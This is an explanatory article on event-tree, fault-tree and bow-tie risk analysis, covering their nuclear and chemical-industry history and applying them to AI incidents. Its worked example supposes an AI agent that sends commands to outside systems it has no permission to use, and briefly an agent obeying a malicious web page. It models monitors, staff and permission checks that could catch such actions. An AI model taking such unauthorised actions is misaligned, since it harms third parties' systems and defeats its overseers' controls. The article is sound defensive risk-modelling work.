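# Event tree and bow-tie analysis of AI incidents

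## What are event trees and bow-ties?

Event trees and bow-ties are diagrams that safety engineers use to work out how an accident could unfold and what might stop it. An event tree starts from one unwanted event, such as a burst pipe, and branches forward through what may happen next to a set of possible outcomes. A bow-tie puts one unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. The connecting lines show the measures that should prevent the event or limit the harm. Event trees developed in the nuclear industry and bow-ties in the chemical industry, and most of the experience with them comes from those industries. Researchers now draw similar diagrams for artificial intelligence (AI), where the unwanted event might be a program deleting a company's records or operators losing the ability to stop a program.

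### Risk as a list of scenarios

The clearest statement of what such diagrams are for came a few years after the diagrams themselves. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that anybody who analyses a risk has to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? For a single scenario the answers form a triplet: a description of the scenario (s), its probability (p) and the damage it does (x). The risk is the whole set of triplets:

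R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, as people often do, because a single number hides the difference between a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person both give one expected death, yet hardly anybody would treat the two alike. It is better to keep the whole list of scenarios, with the probability and damage of each. An analyst can then sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities starting from the worst, which yields a curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given amount of harm. Since nobody knows the probabilities exactly, Kaplan and Garrick replaced each one with a distribution over the values it might have, which turned the single curve into a family of curves.

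The scenarios on the list must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same accident twice. The list should also be complete, though no real list is. Critics of early reactor studies worried less about the scenarios on the list than about the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a last category, "other", and giving it a probability like the rest. There is always at least one piece of evidence about this category, which is that nothing in it has happened so far. That evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching, so it is more useful for a type of pump with decades of service than for a new machine.

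### Forward: the event tree

Sixteen years later, Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, explained how to find the scenarios. He advised first writing down the scenario in which everything goes to plan. Every risk scenario departs from that path at some point, and the occurrence at that point is the *initiating event*. The scenario then continues until it reaches an *end state*. Because more than one thing can happen along the way, each initiating event leads to a branching set of scenarios, called an event tree.

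Suppose a fire starts in the storeroom of an occupied office building. The building has an alarm, which should get people out, and a sprinkler, which should put the fire out. Each is a *barrier*, meaning a measure that can stop a sequence of events or reduce the harm it does. The event tree divides first on whether the alarm sounds and then on whether the sprinkler works. Engineers call each division a *branch point*. Two branch points with two possibilities each make four paths. The probabilities below are invented, with the alarm working nine times in ten and the sprinkler nineteen times in twenty.

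| Alarm | Sprinkler | End state | Chance, once a fire has started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Everybody leaves; some water damage | 0.855 |
| Works | Fails | Everybody leaves; the building burns | 0.045 |
| Fails | Works | Nobody is warned; the fire goes out | 0.095 |
| Fails | Fails | The building burns with people inside | 0.005 |

Each row is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets of scenario, likelihood and consequence. The scenarios do not overlap, and their likelihoods add up to one. Adding the likelihoods, starting with the worst consequence, gives two points on the risk curve: a 0.005 chance that the building burns with people inside, and a 0.05 chance that it burns at all.

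The figures in the last column come from multiplying along each path, which is correct only if the sprinkler is equally likely to fail whether or not the alarm does. In a real building, that may not hold. Suppose one heat detector triggers both, and every sprinkler failure comes from a dead detector that also silences the alarm. The bottom row then rises tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, although neither barrier has become less reliable. *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to a large US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of reactor accidents, notes that a tree can include dependent events as well as independent ones, provided the analyst defines the dependencies properly.

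### Backward: the fault tree

The event tree includes the sprinkler's one-in-twenty chance of failure, but it doesn't show where that figure came from or how the sprinkler might fail. To find the causes, engineers reason backward from the failure and draw a *fault tree*.

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as "no water comes out of the sprinkler", called the *top event* because it is drawn at the top of the page. Below it, the analyst writes the possible causes and joins them with logical gates. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough, as with a closed valve, a blocked pipe or a loss of water pressure. An AND gate means that all the causes must occur together. If the building has a reserve tank, for example, pressure is lost only when the mains supply fails and the tank is empty. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at basic failures for which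 data exist.

An event tree runs forward, roughly in order of time, from one event to its many possible outcomes, while a fault tree runs backward from one outcome to the many combinations of causes that could produce it. Kaplan called them outgoing and incoming trees. In practice people use them together. The reactor engineers of the 1970s had very little direct experience of events such as emergency cooling failing after a pipe break, so they estimated most of their branch probabilities with fault trees, working up from valves and pumps, which they knew more about.

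### Both at once: the bow-tie

An analyst can also start in the middle. Kaplan mentions picking a "middle state" and drawing trees both into it and out of it, which is the structure of a bow-tie. The middle state is still called the top event, a term from fault trees, even though it sits at the centre of the diagram.

In the office building, the top event could be the fire itself. The *threats* are on the left of the diagram. These are causes that could each lead to a fire if nothing stopped them: a heater left on overnight, a damaged cable, an overheating battery. Preventive barriers, such as a timer on the heater and a circuit breaker for the cable, are on the lines from the threats to the fire. The mitigating barriers, here the alarm and the sprinkler, are to the right of the fire, followed by the injuries and the burnt building. The diagram is called a bow-tie because its lines converge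 on the centre from one side and spread out from it on the other. The fire is both the top event of the reasoning on the left and the initiating event of the reasoning on the right.

Before the bow-tie had its name, Dan Nielsen, an engineer at the Danish nuclear research centre Risø, gave a good reason to begin in the middle of an accident rather than follow each cause all the way through. Nielsen (1971), in *The Cause/Consequence Diagram Method as a Basis for Quantitative Accident Analysis*, observed that if one drew every path from every cause to every consequence, many would run through the same point and be identical from there on. A reactor may overheat for a dozen unrelated reasons, for example, but the same safety systems have to respond each time. Nielsen called such a point a "critical event" and proposed searching from it in both directions, with a fault tree for the causes and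 a branching diagram for the consequences. It seemed to him overwhelmingly difficult to start instead from an arbitrary fault, such as one valve closing by accident, and find everything that might follow.

The usual bow-tie is simpler than the two trees it combines. It generally has no AND or OR gates and often no numbers, so a plant operator or manager can understand it at a glance. That is much of its appeal, but a row of barriers on a line does not show whether one fault could disable several of them. Some analysts keep the full logic of both trees and calculate with it. People also call the result a bow-tie, so readers need to check which kind is meant.

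### Where the diagrams came from

Fault trees are the oldest of the three methods. Bell Labs created them in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme by combining decision trees with Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false values, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). Boeing and other aerospace firms adopted them, and nuclear engineers followed.

Who drew the first event tree is less certain. An unnamed British engineer, commenting on *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a blog post by the NRC's historian, described a paper he wrote in August 1968 for the designers of a reactor at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. He says he drew diagrams of what could follow each initiating event and calculated the frequency of every end point from the frequency of the initiating event and the failure rate he allowed each safety system. He says the Americans later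 called such diagrams event trees. He gives a report number, but the claim that he came first is his own.

The first large use of event trees was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. The US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen in 1972 to estimate the chance and consequences of a major reactor accident, and nearly sixty people worked on the project. The study was the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400*), an attempt to find every accident sequence that mattered and work out its probability and consequences. Wellock considers its main innovation to be combining fault trees and event trees into one method. Reviewers soon attacked the study's figures and its reassuring summary, but the method remained in use.

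Rasmussen's team took the idea of the event tree from business schools, where analysts used decision trees to plan under uncertainty. They changed the name because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so an accident involves few decisions. Their introductory example starts with a broken coolant pipe and goes through five safety functions in turn, from shutting the reactor down to keeping the containment building sealed. Each function either succeeds or fails, which gives 2⁵ = 32 sequences even without considering individual components such as pumps.

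The origin of the bow-tie is less clear. Risktec (2018), a consultancy that has long worked with the method, calls it "a little hazy". The usual account is that the diagram first appeared in 1979, in notes for a hazard analysis course that the chemical company ICI gave at the University of Queensland in Australia. TUHH's *Bow-tie analysis* (2019), a summary from the Hamburg University of Technology, gives the same year and also calls the exact origin unclear. A history of ICI's safety work published by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, suggests that this account has become garbled. In that history, James Hawksley, later ICI's process safety adviser, remembers his colleague David Gill presenting the technique on an internal course in 1975. Gill's paper was included in the 1979 edition of the course notes, but staff at Queensland received those notes only in 2007. Another account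 credits Derek Viner, who drew a similar figure for his students at an Australian college in 1979. The bow-tie probably dates from the second half of the 1970s, most likely from inside ICI, and probably owes something to cause-consequence diagrams like Nielsen's, a connection that The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* also draws.

For a decade few people used the bow-tie. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that companies understood far too little about the hazards of their own operations, and many began looking for better ways to manage them. Shell paid for research into the bow-tie and in the early 1990s became the first major company to build it fully into its business. Other oil and chemical firms followed, partly because the diagram is easy to read. IEC 62502 is now the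 international standard for event trees, and IEC 31010, a general standard on risk assessment, covers both techniques.

### Why use them for AI?

Regulators have begun to ask for something like this kind of analysis. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both expect developers of the most advanced systems to assess large-scale risks, but largely leave open how. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. To fill that gap, the paper looks to older industries, and to WASH-1400 in particular, as proof that one can break a complicated failure into smaller events and put a probability on each.

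They also see a weakness in the comparison. A reactor's designer can list most of the ways its parts may fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose language model, because people use it for tasks its developers never imagined and its mistakes can look just like correct answers. This is a serious problem for a fault tree, which is only as good as its list of causes. It matters less for an event tree, because an analyst can take the first error as given and study what follows.

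The events that follow an AI system's error matter more now that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can run commands, change files and operate accounts on real computer systems. A chatbot's error was a wrong sentence on a screen, and somebody still had to act on it. If an agent sets out to delete the wrong database, it may or may not have the permissions to do so. A monitoring program may or may not raise the alarm, and the person on duty may or may not read the message in time. There may or may not be a backup. Each of these is a branch point in an event tree, and a company that runs agents has reason to know, before the first error, how many of the paths end in a loss that it cannot undo.

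## How is an event tree built and calculated?

Most of the work on an event tree comes before any arithmetic. An analyst has to decide what counts as the start of an accident, which barriers could still stop it, and what it means for each barrier to work. Correct arithmetic cannot fix a bad choice at this stage. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2018), a draft manual for the US regulator of offshore drilling, sets out the procedure. The same steps work equally well on an invented example in which a company is testing an AI agent that occasionally acts on somebody else's computer system without authorisation.

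### Drawing the tree

The first step is to define the end states, which appear at the right-hand edge of the finished diagram. Cross and Youngblood start there because the end states determine what else belongs in the analysis. Their example concerns oil escaping from a well into the sea, so they leave out the diverter, which protects the crew but does not stop a spill. If the harm that matters to the AI company is damage to the outside system, its tree can leave out the cost of an abandoned test.

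The next step is to define the initiating event precisely enough that two people reading the same log would count the same number of events. "The agent misbehaves" is too vague. "The agent sends a command to a system it has no permission to use" is better, although someone still has to decide whether forty commands in one session count as one event or forty. The initiating event has a frequency rather than a probability because it can happen more than once a year. In this example, it happens 10 times a year. That figure applies only to a given amount of testing, so if the company doubles the number of runs, it should expect about 20 events a year.

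Several initiating events can share one tree if the same barriers apply to each and have the same chance of working. Cross and Youngblood group two causes of a "kick", a surge of oil or gas into a well during drilling, because the crew responds to both the same way. An AI agent misreading its instructions and an agent obeying a malicious web page could also share a tree, unless the monitor is much better at detecting one than the other.

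Event trees are needed for common, mild initiating events as well as dramatic ones. According to Cross and Youngblood, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that most of the risk came from almost everyday disturbances, and less from the large pipe break that had dominated safety thinking until then. The everyday disturbances were milder, but they happened so often that the safety systems had many more chances to fail.

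To find the barriers, the analyst writes out each step of the response the designers intended, through to a good outcome, and then asks what would happen if each step failed. In the example, a monitoring program should raise an alarm and staff should then halt the run. If either step fails, the outside system's own defences may still contain the action. The analyst puts the barriers into the tree in the order they would come into play during the accident, because whether an earlier barrier worked may change the probability that a later one will.

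Each barrier also needs a success criterion, a statement of exactly what it must do to count as working. A drilling ship might hold its position with four of its six thrusters in calm water but need all six in a storm, so "the thrusters work" is not a usable criterion. The monitor could count as working if an alarm reaches the person on duty within two minutes, the staff if they stop the run before the agent has done any damage, and the outside defences if the action causes no lasting damage. These cut-offs are a simplification, since an alarm that arrives ten seconds late counts as a failure even though it might still help.

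Then the analyst draws the branches. Three barriers that either work or fail would make eight paths, but some branches are unnecessary. Staff cannot respond to an alarm that never sounded, so the tree has no branch point for them after a missed alarm. If they halt the run in time, it no longer matters whether the outside defences would have held, so that branch point is left out too. This leaves five paths. Each removal is an assumption that can be wrong. For example, somebody might happen to look at the agent's log without any alarm, and if that happens often enough, the tree should include a branch for it.

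A branch point can have more than two outcomes, as long as they do not overlap and their probabilities add up to one. The example has two outcomes at each branch point, which gives three end states: the staff halt the run before harm, the outside defences contain the action, or the action causes uncontained harm.

### Multiplying along the paths

The analyst now gives every branch a conditional probability, which is its probability given the earlier events on the same path. The figures here are invented. The monitor raises an alarm with probability 0.9. If it does, staff halt the run before harm with probability 0.95. If there is no alarm or no halt, the outside defences contain the action with probability 0.7.

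The frequency of a path is the frequency of the initiating event times the product of the conditional probabilities along it:

f(path) = f₀ × P(b₁ | I) × P(b₂ | I, b₁) × … × P(bₙ | I, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁)

Here f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event I, and b₁ to bₙ are the branches the path takes. The vertical bar means "given". For a missed alarm followed by a failure of the outside defences, the frequency is 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3 times a year.

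| Monitor | Staff | Outside defences | End state | Probability | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Halt the run | Not needed | Halted before harm | 0.855 | 8.55 |
| Alarm | Too late | Hold | Contained | 0.0315 | 0.315 |
| Alarm | Too late | Fail | Uncontained harm | 0.0135 | 0.135 |
| No alarm | Not called on | Hold | Contained | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| No alarm | Not called on | Fail | Uncontained harm | 0.03 | 0.3 |

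The last step is to add up the frequencies of the paths that share an end state. Staff halt the run 8.55 times a year, and the outside defences contain the action 1.015 times a year. Uncontained harm occurs 0.135 + 0.3 = 0.435 times a year, or about once every 28 months. If the events arrive at random and at a steady rate, this frequency gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.435), or about 35 per cent, of at least one case of uncontained harm in a given year.

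The probabilities of the five paths add up to one, as they should. Checking this sum is easy and catches errors in published work. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model agents that list the barriers in reactor event trees, and explains the method with a small tree for a large pipe break. The reactor core survives only if emergency injection and containment spray both work. If injection fails, the core melts whether or not the spray works, so the tree correctly has no further branch there. But the formula for that path still multiplies by the probability that the spray fails. If each system works nine times in ten, the probabilities of the three paths add up to only 0.91, because the probability of meltdown comes out as 0.10 instead of 0.19.

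### Why the probabilities must be conditional

In the example, the outside defences have the same chance of failure, 0.3, whether or not the monitor raised an alarm. That figure may be far too low when the monitor has missed something. If the agent has found a valid password and its commands look like those of an ordinary user, the outside defences fail to detect it for the same reason the monitor does. If they fail 0.8 of the time after a missed alarm, the probability of the path through both failures rises from 0.03 to 0.08, and the expected frequency of uncontained harm rises from 0.435 to 0.935 times a year. The chance of at least one such harm in a year rises from about 35 to about 61 per cent.

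Measuring the outside defences more carefully on their own would not have revealed the problem. A company that tested them on a representative sample of the agent's unauthorised actions would measure a failure rate of 0.35, because nine in ten of those actions set off the alarm, and the failure rate is only 0.3 when it sounds. Using 0.35 on every branch gives 0.51 harms a year, a little over half the true figure. To calculate the true figure, the company would have to test the outside defences specifically on the actions that the monitor missed.

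Engineers call two failures A and B dependent when P(A and B) differs from P(A) × P(B). Cross and Youngblood point out that P(A and B) is usually larger, so an analyst who ignores dependence will tend to underestimate the risk. They distinguish several ways it can arise. Two machines may need the same power supply, the failure of one may damage the other, or a single fire may reach both. Human errors can also be dependent, and most methods for estimating them assume that one mistake makes the next more likely. A barrier that works can also change the probabilities of later events. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) showed on a simulated chemical plant that a prescribed response to a fault can open a new route for an attacker.

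*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. It gives the example of phishing, where attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so an analyst who treats every attempt as an independent, identical trial will underestimate the next one's chance of success. The same problem arises with the ten unauthorised actions a year if the agent, or a later version of it, can learn from the ones that failed.

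### Common-cause failure

When an analyst knows why two barriers might fail together, the model should include that reason, as with the valid password. There will always be other reasons that nobody thought of, and for barriers of the same kind, engineers account for these by adding a common-cause failure, which is the failure of several barriers for one shared reason. A common-cause failure needs something that can disable each unit and something that links the units, such as the same design, maintenance crew or location. For example, heat can disable two identical circuits that are linked by sharing a cabinet. Duplicating a part therefore adds less safety than it seems to, and NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* says that common-cause failure "defeats redundancy" when the backup uses similar components.

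The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. It divides the failures of each unit into those that are its own and a fraction β (beta) that it shares with its twin. If each unit fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is approximately

Q = [(1 − β)q]² + βq

The squared term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide, and the other term covers the shared ones.

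Suppose the AI company adds a second monitor, and each of the two misses 0.1 of the unauthorised actions. If they fail independently, both miss the same action 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time. If a fifth of the failures are shared, β is 0.2 and both miss it 0.08² + 0.02 = 0.0264 of the time, more than two and a half times as often. A third monitor of the same kind would only reduce this to about 0.0205, and adding more could not bring it below 0.02, the shared part.

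Analysts can estimate β for hardware from maintenance records. Cross and Youngblood work through a history of 100 single failures and three occasions when both units failed at once. Each double failure involves two units, so β is (2 × 3) / (100 + 2 × 3), or about 0.057. For a first rough estimate, they suggest a β between 0.05 and 0.10. Even a β that small can account for nearly all of the risk that every unit fails together. In their example of three mud pumps, each failing once in 10,000 times, independent failures would disable all three once in a trillion times. If 7 per cent of failures are shared, the figure is seven in a million, which is seven million times higher. The β of one-fifth in the monitoring example is deliberately larger than these hardware figures, since two AI monitors may have more in common than two pumps.

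The beta-factor model suits only near-identical units that have to work at about the same time. The company's monitor and the outside system's defences differ and are run by different people, so it makes more sense to estimate the conditional probability directly.

### Fault trees beneath the branches

The top event of that tree is "no alarm reaches the person on duty within two minutes", the opposite of the success criterion. Suppose it can happen in three ways. The agent's log may fail to reach the monitor (0.02), the monitor may read the log but classify the action as harmless (0.07), or the main and backup message channels may both fail to deliver the alarm. Each channel fails with probability 0.1. An AND gate joins the two channel failures, so their probabilities multiply to 0.01 if they are independent. An OR gate joins the three ways, and adding their probabilities gives 0.10.

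Each of these ways is a *minimal cut set*, a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event, but only if all of them occur. Adding up the probabilities of the cut sets slightly overstates the probability of the top event, because two cut sets can occur at once. The exact figure here is 0.098. Engineers accept the error when failures are rare, and for similar reasons their software often treats the success of a barrier as certain. Cross and Youngblood advise more exact methods once a failure probability goes above about 0.01, and every barrier in the AI example is well above that.

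Fault trees also show dependencies that the event tree does not. In Cross and Youngblood's drilling model, a stack of valves on the seabed can close a well in several ways. One device squeezes shut around the drill pipe, and another cuts through the pipe and seals the hole. The same pair of control units operates both devices, so if both units fail for a shared reason, neither device will close. An analyst who treated the devices as separate barriers and multiplied their failure probabilities would miss this dependency. The software accounts for it by joining the fault trees of all the barriers on a path before it calculates anything, so that the shared failure appears once, as an event that disables both barriers.

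Joined-up models grow quickly. The drilling example is deliberately simple but still produces 10,551 cut sets, of which the four largest account for over 99 per cent of the total probability. Analysts therefore tell the software to discard cut sets below some threshold, but if the threshold is too high, whole outcomes disappear. At the highest threshold Cross and Youngblood tried, the results included only the limited release of oil and omitted the three longer and more serious kinds of spill.

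### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

So far every input has been a single number, but nobody knows the probabilities in an AI event tree that precisely. Monte Carlo simulation replaces each number with a range or distribution of possible values. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the whole tree and records the results, then repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution for each end state.

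Suppose the company knows only that the unauthorised actions happen between 5 and 15 times a year, that the monitor misses between 0.05 and 0.15 of them, that staff act too late on between 0.02 and 0.08 of the alarms, and that the outside defences fail between 0.1 and 0.5 of the time. If every value within a range is equally likely and each input is drawn separately, the average is still 0.435 harms a year, but nine in ten results fall between roughly 0.13 and 0.9. The best values together give 0.03 and the worst give 1.6, but these extremes rarely occur because all four inputs must be at their limits at once. About half of the spread comes from the outside defences, so a company that wanted a firmer estimate would do well to test those first.

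Drawing each input separately can be a mistake. Two monitors that are copies of each other have the same true failure rate, even if the analyst doesn't know what it is. Suppose that rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, an average of 0.1. If the failures are otherwise independent, the chance that both monitors fail is either 0.0004 or 0.0324, which averages 0.0164. Drawing a separate rate for each monitor would give an average of only 0.01. Cross and Youngblood show the same effect for two identical valves, where drawing one value for both raises the average from 1.0 to 2.7 in a million. This effect is separate from common-cause failure, and an analyst may have to allow for both.

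The choice of distribution can also distort the result. Engineers often use the lognormal, which has a long tail towards high values. This matters little for a valve that fails once in a thousand times, but when the average failure probability is 0.5, a good part of the tail lies above 1, which is impossible for a probability. If the software discards those draws, the average in Cross and Youngblood's example drops from 0.5 to 0.33, and the barrier looks more reliable than the analyst intended.

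Monte Carlo simulation, which Touzet and colleagues list among the ways to deal with scarce data, helps only in a limited sense. Drawing a thousand samples from a guessed range adds no information to the guess, and if the input ranges are too narrow, the output range will be too. The simulation also doesn't change the structure of the tree. In the example above, it can't account for the outside defences failing more often after a missed alarm, because no input allows for it.

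### Which barrier is worth improving?

An importance measure ranks the parts of a model by how much they affect the result. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined such measures for the US nuclear regulator, to evaluate reactor containments and other safety functions. Three measures are in common use. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the total risk that comes from sequences in which a given part fails. Risk reduction worth is the present risk divided by the risk if the part never failed. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the part always failed divided by the present risk. The quantities used in all three are easy to calculate for the earlier version of the agent example, in which the outside defences fail with probability 0.3 on every path.

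| Barrier | Share of harm from paths where it fails | Harms a year if it never failed | Harms a year if it always failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 69% | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| Staff | 31% | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Outside defences | 100% | 0 | 1.45 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because every harmful path contains two failures. The outside defences rank highest on the first two measures because no harm occurs unless they fail. They rank lowest on risk achievement worth, at 3.3 compared with 6.9 for both the monitor and the staff. The monitor and the staff tie because an alarm that nobody acts on has the same effect as no alarm.

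Risk reduction worth helps a company choose what to improve, and risk achievement worth helps it decide what it must not let lapse. In the drilling model, a pressure regulator contributes only 0.2 per cent of the risk because it rarely fails. If it did fail, the risk would nearly double, so its maintenance would be a poor place to save money. NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* likewise cautions that different measures give different insights, and says that an expert panel decides the final ranking of reactor equipment.

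No barrier will ever be perfect, so it is more realistic to calculate the effect of a partial improvement. Halving the failures of the outside defences would cut the harm from 0.435 to 0.218 a year. Halving the monitor's misses would cut it to 0.293, and halving the staff's late responses would cut it to 0.368. But the outside defences belong to somebody else, so the company's best choice is to improve the monitor.

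How much the company should be willing to pay for a better monitor depends heavily on whether the failures are linked. If the outside defences fail after 80% of missed alarms, and that rate stays the same when there are fewer misses, halving the misses prevents 0.39 harms a year, compared with 0.14 under the earlier assumption of independence.

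## How is a bow-tie built, and what counts as a barrier?

The event tree for the AI agent starts from ten unauthorised actions a year and takes that figure as given. A bow-tie puts the same event in the centre and adds its causes, so the company can see where the ten come from and what keeps the number down. Manton, Johnson and colleagues wrote in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (2017) that the quality of bow-ties in industry "varies from excellent to abysmal", partly because there were no agreed rules. They were helping to prepare a guide that would supply those rules, *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018). The guide is from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and the Energy Institute (EI), a professional body in London.

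### From the hazard outwards

Building a bow-tie starts with writing down the *hazard*, the activity or material that could do harm. It has to be specific. Manton and colleagues prefer "storing 50 tons" of liquefied gas in a particular kind of tank to "liquefied gas", because a general hazard leads to a diagram too general to use. "Artificial intelligence" would also be too general. For the company in the example, the hazard is testing an AI agent that can run commands and has live access to the internet.

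The next element is the top event, the moment when the company loses control of the hazard. It should be early enough that the company can still prevent or limit the harm. In this example, the top event is the same as the event tree's initiating event: the agent sends a command to a system it has no permission to use. "The agent destroys a hospital's records" would be too late, because the harm that the mitigating barriers are meant to prevent or limit would already have happened.

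Manton and colleagues advise a team to write down the consequences next, before the causes, because knowing how bad the event could get helps people define the threats. They recommend describing the worst credible outcome as if no barrier worked. In the example, that outcome is lasting damage to someone else's system.

Each threat must be enough by itself to cause the top event and specific enough to suggest a barrier. "Bad weather" is too vague for a bow-tie about driving, since ice and fog call for different measures, and "the agent makes mistakes" is too vague for the same reason. The company settles on two threats. In the first, the agent misreads its instructions and mistakes an outside system for part of its task. In the second, someone starts a test with the address of a real system instead of a simulated one.

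The team then adds the preventive and mitigating barriers, followed by whatever could weaken them. Manton and colleagues recommend building the whole bow-tie in a workshop with people from operations and maintenance, using sticky notes on a large sheet of paper. They criticize bow-ties drawn at a desk by the cheapest consultant. At an AI company, the workshop should include the people who respond to alarms overnight.

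### The agent example as a bow-tie

The numbers are again invented. The left of the diagram has two lines. The first starts with misread instructions, which occur 200 times a year. A permission check blocks any command whose target is not on a list of permitted systems. The check fails on 4% of the misread instructions, so 8 a year lead to the top event. The second line starts with wrongly configured tests, which occur 20 times a year. A colleague reviews each configuration before the run and misses 10% of the faulty ones, so 2 a year lead to the top event. Together the two lines produce the 10 top events a year from which the event tree starts.

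The second line omits the permission check because a wrongly configured test puts the real system on the list of permitted systems, so the check would let the command pass.

On the right, one line runs from the top event to the lasting damage. It has two barriers: the monitor with the staff who respond to it, and the defences of the outside system.

Adding the left-hand side changes the advice to the company. With the event tree alone, the company's best choice was to halve the monitor's misses, which would cut the harm to 0.293 a year. Halving the failures of the permission check would cut the top events from 10 to 6 and the harm to 0.261. On these figures, the permission check is the better place to start if the two improvements cost about the same.

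### Three tests and three parts

CCPS and the Energy Institute count a measure as a barrier only if it can do its job on its own and passes three tests.

A barrier must be *effective*. A preventive barrier has to be strong and fast enough to stop the threat completely. The standard for a mitigating barrier is lower. Manton and colleagues give the example of a water curtain against leaking ammonia that covers only half the wind directions and reduces the impact by 70 per cent.

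A barrier must be *independent*, which means that no significant shared cause would weaken both it and another barrier on the same line. A second monitor built from the same model as the first would probably not meet this requirement. A barrier must also be independent of the threat, which the permission check is not when the configuration is wrong.

And it must be *auditable*. Somebody has to be able to check that it works, against a stated standard of performance.

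A barrier that has to respond to events also needs something to detect the problem, something or somebody to decide what to do, and something to act. In a chemical plant, these might be a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve. A passive barrier such as a blast wall needs none of these, because its designer anticipated the problem and chose the response in advance. The closest equivalent in AI testing is a machine with no network connection, which would stop both threats without anybody having to notice them, but can't be used for a test that needs the live internet.

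Most measures that AI companies describe as safeguards look different once somebody tries to fill in the three parts.

| Measure | Detect | Decide | Act | Place on the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Reads the target of a command | Compares it with the permitted list | Blocks the command | Barrier |
| Monitor with staff on duty | Monitor flags the action | Person judges the alarm | Person halts the run | Barrier |
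| Monitor that only keeps a log | Monitor flags the action | Nobody, until later | Nothing | Part of a barrier |
| Training course for staff | None | None | None | Supports a barrier |
| Policy document | None | None | None | Supports a barrier at most |
| "More alignment research" | None | None | None | None |

The monitor with staff on duty may be a barrier, provided the staff can halt the run before the damage is done and the company tests that they do. The barrier is the person with the means to stop the run. A policy document cannot stop it, although it may include the important requirement that somebody always be on duty.

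Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, could well do more good than any barrier in the table. But research in general is not itself a barrier, because it can't stop a particular command and nobody can audit it as if it could. A specific result of the research can go on the diagram. If a newly trained agent misreads its instructions 100 times a year instead of 200, the frequency of the first threat halves and the top events fall from 10 to 6.

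The outside system's defences may be good, but they belong to somebody else and the company cannot inspect them, so strictly speaking they fail the third test.

### What weakens a barrier

Once the barriers are in place, the team asks what could stop each one from working. The guide calls these causes *degradation factors*, and the measures against them *degradation controls*. *A prospective method to support Unmanned Aircraft Systems operators*, a paper on drone safety, still uses the older name, "escalation factors". A degradation factor can only disable a barrier, not cause the top event, so it belongs on a side line that joins the barrier from below.

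Manton and colleagues illustrate this with the fuel depot at Buncefield in England, where a petrol tank overflowed on 11 December 2005 and the vapour exploded. The tank had a switch that should have shut off the flow. After maintenance a few months earlier, workers had returned the switch to service in the wrong position, so that in effect it guarded against too little petrol instead of too much. A bow-tie with a box marked "overfill switch" would have been correct but falsely reassuring. The useful entry is the degradation factor, "returned to service in the wrong position", with a test after maintenance as its control.

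For an alarm that relies on an operator, the same source lists four ways the operator can fail. The operator may not see the alarm, may not know how to respond, may be physically unfit to respond, or may be mentally unfit to respond. All four apply to the person watching the AI agent. That person may well have muted the channel after fifty false alarms in a week, so false alarms need a limit. A newcomer may not know which command stops the run, so the training course supports the barrier as a degradation control.

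### Common mistakes

The worst mistake is to draw the failure of a barrier as a threat. Manton and colleagues point out that failed brakes do not make a car go out of control if it is parked in a garage. The threat is driving at speed, and the brakes are a barrier against it. Similarly, a broken permission check does no harm when the agent reads its instructions correctly. If the company adds "permission check fails" as a third threat, occurring 8 times a year, it counts the same 8 events twice, and the diagram shows 18 top events a year instead of 10.

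Copying entries from an AI risk catalogue straight into a bow-tie can turn failed barriers into threats and documentation into barriers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists ways general-purpose AI could cause harm and measures against them. Its definition of a risk source can include the inadequacy of a measure, and one of its measures is documenting how developers collected their data. Both are sensible in a checklist, which is the catalogue's intended use.

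People often make the same mistake by listing "human error" as a threat. Cowley, Scanlon and colleagues (2018), presenting the guide at a safety conference, suggested asking which barrier or control the error would defeat. If there is one, the error is a degradation factor. The wrongly configured test still counts as a threat because the company's diagram begins with starting such a test, and the review comes afterwards. If the company had a network filter that the configuration switched off, the wrong setting would belong beneath the filter as a degradation factor.

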